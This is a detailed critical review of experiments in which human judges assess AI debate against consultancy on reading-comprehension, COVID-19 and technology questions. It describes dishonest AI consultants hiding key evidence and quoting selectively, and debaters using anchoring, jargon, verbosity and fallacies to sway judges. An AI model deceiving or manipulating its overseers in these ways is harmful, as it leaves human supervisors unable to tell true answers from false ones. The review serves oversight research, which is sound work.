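The first trial used the same version of GPT-4 as the earlier study, GPT-4-32k, with no selection among drafts, and debate still beat consultancy. So better models and better drafts can't fully explain the difference from the earlier study, where GPT-4 debates gave no benefit. Chance could be part of the explanation, because the earlier result had a wide confidence interval.

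The judges also worked under different conditions. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every session, let them question the model for as long as they liked and discussed tactics with them. This was close to ideal training for catching GPT-4 in a lie. The judges in the later experiment had learned on easier questions, got no feedback after that and had three rounds at most. They may never have learned to question a dishonest consultant as effectively, which would have lowered the score for consultancy and widened the gap between it and debate. Neither experiment tested this directly.

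### Does it help if the judge can ask questions?

Khan and colleagues ran an interactive and a static version of each protocol. In the static version, the judge only read a finished transcript and chose an answer. A static debate needs no questioner, but a consultancy without one would be little more than a speech, so the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant before the human judge read the transcript.

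Debate beat consultancy in both versions, with p = 0.001 for static and p = 0.048 for interactive. Since each version had about the same number of judgments, the p-values suggest a larger gap in the static version. If they come from ordinary tests on equal groups, they correspond to differences of very roughly 11 and 7 points. The interactive result is close enough to the threshold that the method of analysis could affect whether it is significant, and Khan and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for judgments that share a judge or a question. The balanced design accounts for some of that dependence, but not for the possibility that consultants were unusually convincing on a few of the 47 questions.

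Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to do better when they could direct the debaters to points they were unsure about. It also seems to conflict with pilot experiments by Michael and colleagues, in which debates without input from the judge were confusing and often ended too soon because the honest debater thought the point was already proven. However, the debaters in those pilots decided when to stop. Fixing the number of rounds keeps debates from ending too soon, even without input from the judge.

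In consultancy, a judge's questions matter more because nobody else challenges the consultant. If the rough figures above are right, interactive consultancy did a few points better than static consultancy, which would fit with people being better interrogators than GPT-4-Turbo was. But the experiment wasn't designed to measure that difference, and Khan and colleagues found no significant difference when they looked at how judges varied.

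This is mostly good for developers, because a judge can read a finished debate at any time and several judges can read the same one. In interactive sessions, judges had to wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round.

### How much can a judge's confidence tell us?

Judges in both experiments were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy averaged about 11 points after human debates and 17 after human consultancies. The evidence from Khan and colleagues' experiment is the Brier scores discussed earlier, which reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

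The two groups of judges misjudged their own accuracy in different ways. In the earlier study, judges who gave an answer a probability above 90% were overconfident in every condition. When they gave an answer at least 95% after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The judges in the later study were underconfident in debates generally.

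Training might explain some of this. Khan and colleagues first showed judges a score that rewarded honest probabilities, but many judges misread it and thought they should always be as confident as possible. The researchers dropped the score, asked judges in plain words to give well-calibrated answers, and had them all play a calibration game for an hour or two. They also capped confidence at 95%.

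Discarding low-confidence verdicts worked well in this experiment. In static debates, dropping verdicts with confidence below 75% left 65% of the verdicts, of which 94% were correct. At every cut-off the researchers tried, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. If static debates had the same 88% accuracy as debates overall, about 77% of the discarded verdicts were also correct, although the judges had reported less than 75% confidence in them.

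But sorting verdicts by confidence would have worked less well in the earlier study, where even the most confident verdicts on human debates were wrong 12% of the time. A supervisor would have to measure calibration for the particular judges and task before relying on a confidence cut-off.

### What went wrong when judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read every session that ended in a wrong verdict (in the earlier study, only those with human arguers) and noted the causes. A session could have several causes, so the columns below don't add up to 100%. Judging from the percentages, Michael and colleagues reviewed 25 failed consultancies and 24 failed debates, and Khan and colleagues reviewed about 104 and 57.

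| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues: consultancies | Michael and colleagues: debates | Khan and colleagues: consultancies | Khan and colleagues: debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge can't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side uses the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooks a clear argument or piece of evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
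| Judge relies on a mistaken intuition | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Honest side doesn't properly answer the other side | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |
| Judge stops after one round | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Correct answer needs large inferences beyond the text | 8% | 4% | 4% | 14% |

The main failure in consultancy occurs when the consultant quotes passages that seem to support the wrong answer and avoids those that would refute it. When the judge asks for evidence on the other side, the consultant says there isn't any. An honest consultant would often truthfully say the same thing, so the judge learns almost nothing from the reply. Judges in the earlier study said this uncertainty made human consultancies considerably harder to judge than debates. In the later study, 12 of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire found debates easier, and 13 said they relied mostly on quotes.

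This failure could account for the whole advantage of debate. If judges had obtained the missing evidence in all of those sessions and then chosen correctly, accuracy in the earlier study's human consultancies would have risen from 74% to about 88%, a little above debate. In the later study, the error rate in consultancies would have fallen from 22% to about 6%, half the rate in debates. These are best-case estimates, because some sessions had other problems.

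Judges in the earlier study found ways to counter dishonest consultants. They asked for the text on either side of a quote, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also made up a plausible case for the opposite answer and challenged the consultant to disprove it. Dishonest consultants adapted by learning to seem cooperative when a judge became suspicious. Michael and colleagues expect judges to have a harder time when the source is much larger than a short story, because consultants can hide more and judges have less idea where to look.

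Debates fail for more varied reasons, but most often because the honest debater didn't use better evidence that was available. GPT-4-Turbo often repeated a quote from an earlier round when the story contained another that would have settled the question. Both teams find this encouraging, because a more capable honest debater should make fewer such mistakes.

That conclusion calls for caution. Somebody who knows the right answer and has the whole story open can nearly always find a quote the losing debater should have used. The analysis is also one-sided because it covers only the debates judges got wrong. A dishonest debater who missed a winning argument would appear among the debates judges got right, which nobody searched for mistakes. Michael and colleagues explain that such a search would be difficult because it means inventing a better lie and then guessing whether the judge would have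 believed it. More capable debaters would presumably make fewer mistakes on both sides.

Some of the judges' own errors look easier to fix. In a third of the failed debates in the earlier study, the judge stopped after one round or right after switching answers, before anyone could reply to the reasoning behind the verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both cases. The later experiment used a fixed three rounds, so judges could not stop after the first.

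Even with attentive judges and skilled debaters, some correct answers would still be hard to demonstrate with quotes. This was the case in 26% of the failed debates in the later experiment. For example, a question about a character's motive might depend on the tone of the whole story, so that no single passage proves the answer in 150 words. The wrong answer may still have a clear quote in its favour.

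## Why did debate not help judges who could skim the text?

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was measured with judges who could not read the story. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debate twice on QuALITY with judges who could skim it, and both times the judges did no better with arguments than without them. Those experiments also compared debate with a control group that had no consultants, and most of the control judges already had excerpts from the story supporting each answer.

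### Ninety seconds with a long story

Judges in the single-turn study had 90 seconds with a story of roughly 5,000 words, and they rotated through three conditions. In one they had only the story. In another they also had excerpts the writers had picked for each answer, and they could click an excerpt to see it highlighted in the story. In the third they had all of this plus a written argument for each answer.

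One question asked what showed that Si Pond, a space pilot, was humble. The correct answer was that he had no idea people in a smart bar would see him as a celebrity. The writer defending it quoted his confusion when a woman there recognises his pin. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending it quoted a line saying he would have preferred something more tangible. Both answers sound reasonable, and neither writer mentions the other's evidence.

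Parrish and colleagues show overall accuracy only in a chart, but they give percentages for three groups of questions, sorted by how they picked each question's wrong answer.

| Why the researchers chose this wrong answer | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had misled readers in a hurry | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Readers with unlimited time rated it the best wrong answer | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
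| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

About half the questions belong in the bottom row. No matter how the rest are split between the other two rows, overall accuracy must have been between 65% and 69% with the story alone, about 73% with excerpts added, and 70% or 71% with arguments added as well. So excerpts raised accuracy by roughly five to eight points, and adding arguments then lowered it by two or three.

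The loss may be noise. Each condition has about 4,400 judgments (1,472 questions with three judgments each), so the margin of error on the difference is about two points if the judgments are independent, and probably wider because of clustering. Still, the sample is large enough to make a benefit of more than a point or two unlikely.

### What the judges did with the arguments

The median judge took 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with excerpts and 57 with excerpts and arguments. Two arguments near the 500-character limit come to about 170 words, which take most people roughly 40 seconds to read. Judges who spent only three extra seconds must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them or spent less time on the story.

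In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who didn't. Those who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them.

The arguments did have some influence. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Judges also favoured answers with more excerpts, by 4.2 points per excerpt when they saw arguments and 2.8 when they didn't. Some judges seem to have gone by the amount of support rather than its content.

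Judges' carelessness is probably not the main explanation. About one task in ten was an attention check, which in the conditions with excerpts paired the wrong answer with material from an unrelated question. The median judge got 89% of the checks right.

### Five minutes, a rebuttal and the option to abstain

The two-turn study was meant to give debate a better chance of helping. It used 16 selected judges, a five-minute limit and rebuttals to the old arguments. Judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. A control condition had the same two stages with excerpts but no arguments.

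Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. They earned a bonus for correct answers and a smaller one for abstaining, and they lost money for wrong answers. Under the simple pay scheme, judges did best to abstain when they were less than about 60% sure. They were more confident than the researchers had expected, so a later scheme raised this threshold to about 75%. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes abstentions.

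| Pay scheme | What judges saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Excerpts, first judgment | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple | Excerpts, second judgment | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | The same, plus rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Encouraging abstention | Excerpts, first judgment | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
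| Encouraging abstention | Excerpts, second judgment | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Encouraging abstention | Excerpts and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Encouraging abstention | The same, plus rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the simple scheme, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with them and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They were confidently wrong more often when they had arguments. Under the more cautious scheme, the gap in accuracy disappears once abstentions are left out. Judges under that scheme got more answers right at the second stage, but the gain was about the same without arguments (3.4 points) as with them (4.1), so little of the gain can be due to the rebuttals.

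Abstentions roughly tripled under the cautious scheme. But the scheme came later in the study, and the researchers told judges at the same time that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. In an earlier survey, several judges had said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive. The increase could have come from the payment scheme, the reminder or practice.

Parrish and colleagues tested these differences with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions. Leaving out abstentions, they found no significant effect of arguments, the second stage or the pay scheme, and no interaction between them. When they used the full slider instead, only the pay scheme had a significant effect.

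The reported statistics imply that the analysis of slider ratings covered only 13 judges, so its null result doesn't rule out much. How large a benefit the test could miss depends on how much the effect of arguments varied between judges, which the paper doesn't report. If that effect had a standard deviation of ten points, the true benefit would have to be eight or nine points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the same assumption, the three-point loss under the simple scheme is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a loss of about nine points to a gain of about three. The paper's conclusion that debate is "potentially harmful" to accuracy on such questions is therefore weakly supported, though a ten-point benefit looks unlikely.

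### The control group already had the evidence

Both studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts for each answer and some access to the story. This is a demanding test because the writers had picked those excerpts to win. Judges in the control group read no debate, but they still got one of the main benefits a debate is supposed to provide, since someone on each side had already searched the text for the best evidence.

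A judge in assigned consultancy gets evidence from only one side. Excerpts for both answers, even without arguments, would presumably have prevented many of the wrong verdicts in later experiments where a dishonest consultant withheld the key evidence. So debate can beat consultancy by ten points and still not help judges who already have excerpts from both sides. The 2022 results don't contradict the later ones, but they raise the possibility that much of debate's advantage comes from the evidence it brings out.

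In the single-turn study, excerpts and arguments together raised judges' accuracy by about two to four points over the story alone. Excerpts by themselves raised it more, so it would not be fair to call this small gain a benefit of debate.

The pilot for the two-turn study came close to separating the effect of evidence from the effect of argument when judges can't see the full text. Judges first answered using excerpts, with or without arguments, and could open the story only afterwards. Parrish and colleagues report how long those first answers took, but not how accurate they were.

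### Was there too little time?

Longer time limits hardly changed judges' accuracy in the pilots for the single-turn study, although 90 seconds is very little time to weigh two arguments against a story and some judges complained. Parrish and colleagues began with a limit of 60 seconds, raised it to 90 for half the questions in the next round, and tried 120 for half the questions in the last. The gain from extra time was largest for judges who had only the story, and judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. In the main study, judges who took longer on average were no more accurate than the rest.

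These checks suggest that the time limit wasn't the problem, but the judges may still have been rushing. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer. Counting only the time on the clock, a judge who spent 60 seconds per question and got 65% right would make $24.60 an hour, while one who used all 90 seconds and got every question right would make $22. A longer limit won't do much for judges who can earn more by moving on to the next question.

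The two-turn study is better evidence against the time explanation, since its judges had five minutes and could lose money by being wrong, yet the arguments still did not help them. Michael and colleagues describe both earlier studies as limiting judges to 90 seconds, which makes time pressure seem to explain more than it does.

An experiment from the same year also found that help can improve people's accuracy within five minutes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer QuALITY questions with all four options. People got 48.6% right alone and 76.8% when they could chat with a language model that had the story in its context. The model got 59.2% by itself. One participant said the most reliable method was to ask the model for a quote containing the answer and then check it. When the model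 only paraphrased, people could still search the story for a term it had mentioned.

This experiment fits the idea that judges who can open the text benefit mainly from being shown where to look, but it wasn't a debate, and nobody told the model to defend a wrong answer. The results also come from only four people, because Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth who scored 89% without help. Their participants started with no excerpts, so they had much more to gain than the judges in the two-turn study.

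### Mistrust, missing rebuttals and arguable questions

About a quarter of the judges surveyed in the single-turn study (21 of 91) said they distrusted the arguments and stopped using them, or never started. Another 51 said they used them. These answers didn't predict accuracy, though the 51 should have been more accurate if mistrust were the reason the arguments didn't help. Ignoring the arguments seems to have done little harm to the 21 judges' accuracy, perhaps because the arguments were of little help.

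The lack of rebuttals, which Parrish and colleagues had suspected as a cause, doesn't explain much either, judging by their follow-up. In a sample from four stories, 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers and 85% of those for wrong answers clearly responded to the opposing argument. Poor writing is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers gave the arguments and rebuttals average ratings between 7.1 and 7.9 out of 10, although they were rating work they had commissioned.

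One rebuttal is still a limited test of debate. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to be honest when the judge can always ask for another round, and they think it also helps if judges can ask questions. The rebuttal writers knew that nobody would reply to them. Khan and colleagues' static debates beat consultancy without extra rounds on request or questions from judges. None of these experiments tested whether either feature would help debate beat excerpts from both sides.

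The questions may have been part of the difficulty. While rating the arguments, Parrish and colleagues noticed that some questions had one plainly false answer, so its defender had to quote out of context or lie. Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, and the arguments for each seemed about equally convincing. Arguments ought to help more with the factual questions, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the two kinds. Arguable questions can't be the whole explanation, because the later experiments used QuALITY questions too.

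Michael and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits the data better. They suggest that judges who can skim a story may learn more from it than from the arguments, and so give the arguments little attention. That would explain why the arguments added only three seconds to the median time in the single-turn study, and why judges who ignored them did just as well. It may also apply to the two-turn study, where the pilot judges who went on to the main task spent a median of 117 seconds on the story after reading both rounds of arguments.

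## Does debate help judges who already hold beliefs about the question?

The judges in the QuALITY experiments had no opinions about the stories, but people who check an AI system's answers about health or technology will often have opinions, some of them wrong. Two experiments tested debate with judges who already held beliefs about the question. In both, judges were right roughly nine or ten percentage points more often after debate than after assigned consultancy, but each result is less reliable than their similarity suggests. A third experiment tested whether debaters can win by exploiting biases in how people weigh arguments.

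### Believers and sceptics on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judge read a claim, said whether it was true and how sure they were, went through three rounds with GPT-4o, and then answered again. Two of the claims were that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus.

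The researchers searched the web for misinformation as well as reliable pages, so that the side defending a falsehood would also have sources to cite. Their prompt told the models that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. Judges saw the citations but couldn't read the sources.

Across 448 sessions under each protocol, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Final accuracy was ten points higher under debate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points if the sessions were independent, though clustering probably makes the interval wider. The debate judges also started about two points ahead.

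A bigger worry is that the 51 debate judges were hand-picked and had more practice. They may have been more careful readers who made better use of the arguments, even though they knew only slightly more at the outset. Suppose the 17 judges who didn't go on to debate had judged a proportional share of the consultancies, about 112, and got half of them right. The other 51 would then have been right in 63% of their consultancies, and the gap between debate and consultancy would shrink from ten points to about seven. Comparing the same 51 people under both protocols would remove the effect of selection, but not of practice.

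The published abstract reports that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change claims. The advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably about 4.

### Did debate help one group more?

Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. These figures compare the two protocols and don't measure how much judges improved on their initial beliefs. The accuracies and intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's totals, and the intervals again assume that sessions are independent.

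| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 55.9% | 71.1% | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Sceptical | 64.3% | 69.0% | 4.7 points | −4 to 14 |

After debate, the two groups did about equally well. Mainstream judges seem to have gained more mainly because they did worse in consultancy. People who trust official sources might also be quicker to trust a consultant that cites sources, but the experiment didn't test this explanation, and the difference could be due to chance.

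Rahman and colleagues checked the pattern with mixed-effects logistic regressions. In consultancy, a mainstream judge's odds of being right were 0.70 times a sceptic's (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10). In debate they were 1.10 times a sceptic's (0.71 to 1.71). A combined model estimated that this ratio was 1.55 times as high in debate as in consultancy (interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). So the experiment doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, or that it helps sceptics at all.

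The consultancy model adjusts for political stance, while the debate model adjusts for whether the judge lives in a city, a suburb or the countryside, which makes the two ratios harder to compare. None of the models accounts for some of the 121 claims being harder than others.

It is also unclear how closely the judges' beliefs related to the claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to match claims to the topics of the screening survey, and looked for claims on which existing beliefs might sway people. But someone can think that the virus is man-made and have no view on antibody levels in men. The judges had strong opinions about a subject, but may not have had strong opinions about the particular claim.

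### Technologies that few people know about

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and 3D-printed organs, and wrote two opposing general statements about each. One pair was about whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers called judges who picked the true general statement "grounded" and the other judges "erroneous".

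Each judge then chose between two narrower statements. In the supersonic case, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The other was that the country funded exploratory research and dropped it as unviable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The dishonest one replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After three rounds, the judge chose again.

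These beliefs were fairly weak. People's narrower choice matched their general one 67% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and their average confidence beforehand was below 60 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Among the 92 judges who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 judges in consultancy, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't.

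### A gain that started below chance

The p-value of 0.028 is for the change within the debate group, so it doesn't show that debate worked better than consultancy. One group can improve significantly and the other fail to, even if the difference between them isn't significant. The debate group also started unusually low, at 41.3%, which is worse than guessing between two answers, while the consultancy group started almost exactly at chance.

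After debate, 53 of 92 judges (57.6%) gave the right final answer, compared with 39 of 80 (48.8%) after consultancy. The 95% interval for this 8.9-point difference runs from about 6 points in favour of consultancy to 24 in favour of debate. Comparing how much each group's accuracy changed gives a gap of almost 19 points, but ten of those points arise because the debate group was less accurate at the start. The debate group's final accuracy is also not clearly better than guessing. If all 92 judges had tossed a coin, a result at least this far from 50% would occur about 18% of the time.

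Most of the starting gap comes from the erroneous judges. In the debate group, 9 of 45 chose the correct narrower statement beforehand, compared with 12 of 32 in the consultancy group. The consultancy group also had a larger share of grounded judges, 48 of 80 versus 47 of 92.

The groups may have differed in other ways too. The researchers seem to have recruited separately for each protocol, with average pay of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Across the project, they dropped about a quarter of the people they recruited, some for rushing or for failing an attention check that came after the debate or consultancy. They also removed some at random to even out the belief groups. If one protocol was duller, the attention check could have removed different sorts of people from each.

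In two further conditions in the same paper, people read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. These 232 judges (a count inferred from the reported percentages) began at 51%, much like the consultancy group, and reached 59%. Their eight-point gain is half the headline figure and is probably a better estimate of these debates' effect.

Across all 324 debate readers, final accuracy was 58.6%, which is very unlikely to result from guessing (p ≈ 0.002). This is 9.9 points higher than in consultancy, with an interval from −2 to 22. These calculations ignore any similarity between judges who answered about the same topic. The debates probably helped people, but with only 80 judges in consultancy, it is unclear how much better they were than a single adviser.

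### Who changed their minds?

Average accuracy doesn't show how many judges switched to the correct answer and how many switched away from it. A switch from one answer to the other is a belief reversal, and it is harmful when the judge gives up the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues report that debate reduced harmful reversals. The percentages from Carro and colleagues allow a closer look, because the counts in the table can be calculated from them.

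| Judges | Right before | Right after | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (80) | 51% | 49% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate, main condition (92) | 41% | 58% | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Debate, before a group discussion (232) | 51% | 59% | 21 of 119 (18%) | 39 of 113 (35%) |

Many judges changed their minds in consultancy, but they gave up correct answers about as readily as wrong ones. One would expect this if consultants, who argue for the wrong side half the time, are equally persuasive on either side.

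After debate, judges who had been wrong were much more likely to switch than judges who had been right. In the main condition, 19 of the 54 judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. Because more judges started out wrong, random switching would also have produced more corrections than errors, but probably not such a large difference, so the group's improvement probably wasn't just a return to chance.

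Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, although the paper's title credits it with helping people correct their judgments. About 35% of judges who started out wrong ended up right after debate, compared with 41% after consultancy. Debate's advantage was that far fewer judges were talked out of a correct answer (fourth column). An opponent therefore seems most useful as protection against bad advice, which fits the earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues, where debate's whole lead came from sessions with a dishonest consultant.

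Neither study has enough judges to show that the benefit of debate depends on what people believed beforehand. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges benefited most. In the study of little-known technologies, erroneous judges improved most after debate, from 20% to 44%, while grounded judges went from 62% to 70%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the COVID-19 figures compare debate with consultancy, while the others compare judges' accuracy before and after debate. In the study of little-known technologies, final accuracy was 12 points higher with debate than with consultancy among grounded judges and 10 points higher among erroneous ones.

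Most judges who started out wrong were still wrong after a debate. This may be partly because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit a false general belief, so these judges had to give up that belief as well as their answer.

### Learning a fact or judging better?

Carro and colleagues also tested whether reading a debate about one question helps judges answer a related one. Another 89 people read a debate on one subtopic of a technology and then answered a question about a different subtopic of the same technology. For example, after reading the debate on the supersonic ban, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

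Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. The paper takes this as a sign that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main condition. However, the interval for the difference between those two figures runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit on a related question could be much smaller or larger. The 58.4% also isn't clearly above chance, since its 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%. The second question may also have been easier than the first.

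The design also makes some transfer almost inevitable. The researchers told the debaters to keep their arguments consistent with the general statement behind their side, so anyone who learned from the first debate that Concorde carried paying passengers already had a strong hint about the accident. That knowledge is useful, but getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones would matter more to a supervisor who moves on to a new subject.

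### Confidence without accuracy

In both studies, consultancy made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Among the judges of little-known technologies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

In the COVID-19 study, the Brier score (lower is better) worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Accuracy hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase must come from misplaced confidence. A judge who was right 60% of the time but always claimed to be 91% sure would get about the same score. After debate, the Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always claimed to be 85% sure would also score about 0.231. So judges were less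 overconfident after debate than after consultancy, but probably still overconfident.

A supervisor could still make some use of these judges' confidence. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgments from their debate and deliberation conditions, 61% were correct, compared with 75% of those with a stated confidence of at least 85. But only 28% of the judgments were that confident. People who had been unsure before the debate gained about four points more than people who had been confident. This would make sense if firm beliefs are harder to shift, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

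### Can a debater exploit the judge's biases?

A judge with no opinion on the question can still be swayed by how someone argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested four such weaknesses: giving too much weight to what one hears early on (anchoring), overlooking fallacies, being impressed by technical language, and mistaking length for quality.

The researchers took four short detective stories with known solutions and had language models accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, and judges read the debate but not the story. In 64 debates, one side argued in a way designed to trigger one of the biases, and four more debates were ordinary. The manipulative side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of the truth.

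The researchers preregistered the study with 400 participants, each judging one debate, and analysed 369. They excluded two people who failed a question about the story and 29 who read faster than 400 words a minute. The preregistered plan mentioned attention checks in general terms but did not include a reading-speed limit. They did not change the main hypothesis, that judges would shift towards the manipulated side.

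Across all four biases, judgments shifted by 8.6 points towards the manipulated side (p = 0.002). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of debates by arguing this way, and about 41% if the opponent did so instead.

| Bias | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p-value | p-value corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
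| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 | 0.209 |
| All four together | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 | 0.002 | – |

No single bias had a significant effect, most likely because the groups were too small, since the four estimates are so similar and each is based on a fraction of the judges. The experiment doesn't show which bias is the most dangerous. Verbosity has the largest estimate, but the longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of that effect may have been a legitimate response to content.

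The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and moved none of them away, so 8.6 points is a poor estimate of the effect of an ordinary debater's habits. This selection is less of a problem for AI safety, because a model trained to win would also keep the tactics that worked.

The design leaves out rebuttal, the remedy that debate is supposed to provide. To hold everything else constant, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and reused the opponent's turns from the ordinary debate, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon in the rewritten turns. The 8.6 points measure the effect of these tactics when nobody challenges them. An opponent who noticed the tactics might reduce their effect, or might copy them. If the opponent copied them, the two sides' advantages could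 largely cancel out, but the experiment had no debates in which both sides used them.

Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the gap could mean that judges favour whoever speaks first, or that the stories where that side spoke first were easier.

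If about equal numbers of judges saw each order, those figures also imply overall accuracy near 52%, so people can read three turns from each side and still do hardly better than guessing. This doesn't show that the debates were useless, because the researchers had deliberately picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each story found most suspicious, and they didn't test how people would do without a debate.

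Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly said afterwards which side was biased. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, but the question came after the verdict, and judges who had just decided against one side may have been more willing to call it biased. Warning a random half of the judges before they read the debate would be a better test.

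## Does debate beat an AI adviser that is free to choose its answer?

In every comparison that favoured debate over consultancy, the experimenters made the consultant defend the wrong answer about half the time. An ordinary AI adviser gives the answer it reached itself, which on many questions is usually right. Two experiments with human judges have compared something like debate with such an adviser. Neither found an overall gain from the debate-like format, although both used a single round of arguments with no rebuttals.

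### An easy opponent or an untrustworthy one?

Critics object that assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant must often lie. Elasky and colleagues call open consultancy a cleaner baseline because the consultant never has to argue for something false. Michael and colleagues included the lying on purpose because their consultant represents an untrustworthy system.

Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in March 2024, envisioning a consultant trained to win the judge's approval. In *Open consultancy*, the trained consultant's choice is the final answer, while in the human experiments the judge chooses it.

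Roger thinks open consultancy, where the AI adviser chooses which answer to argue for, can sometimes beat debate because training averages out the judge's mistakes. Suppose the true answer is slightly easier to argue for, but the judge's ratings are so erratic that the true side wins only 56% of debates. A consultant that can't predict the judge's errors still gets more reward on average by arguing for the truth, so after enough training it always argues for the truth. In this example, debate gives the right answer 56% of the time and open consultancy gives it 100% of the time.

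The example assumes that seeing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing either one is. Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, objected that debate's strength comes from this comparison. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept it. Roger agreed that debate will probably do better with very capable AI systems, but was unsure when and on which tasks this starts to matter.

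The researcher who defended the 50/50 split also argued in the same discussion that a model trained through debate would learn to choose the answer most likely to win too, so the fair comparison is between open consultancy and an equally open debate. Roger accepted this, and agreed that assigned consultancy is useful to researchers who are trying to make debate work. He gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY. None of the seven papers with human judges trained a consultant, so they don't test his prediction.

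### How often would the adviser have to be right?

Much of this disagreement is about how often the adviser is right. Call that share q. Assigned consultancy sets q at 0.5, but the same data can give an estimate for other values, because accuracy in consultancy is a weighted average:

consultancy accuracy = q × accuracy when the consultant is right + (1 − q) × accuracy when the consultant is wrong

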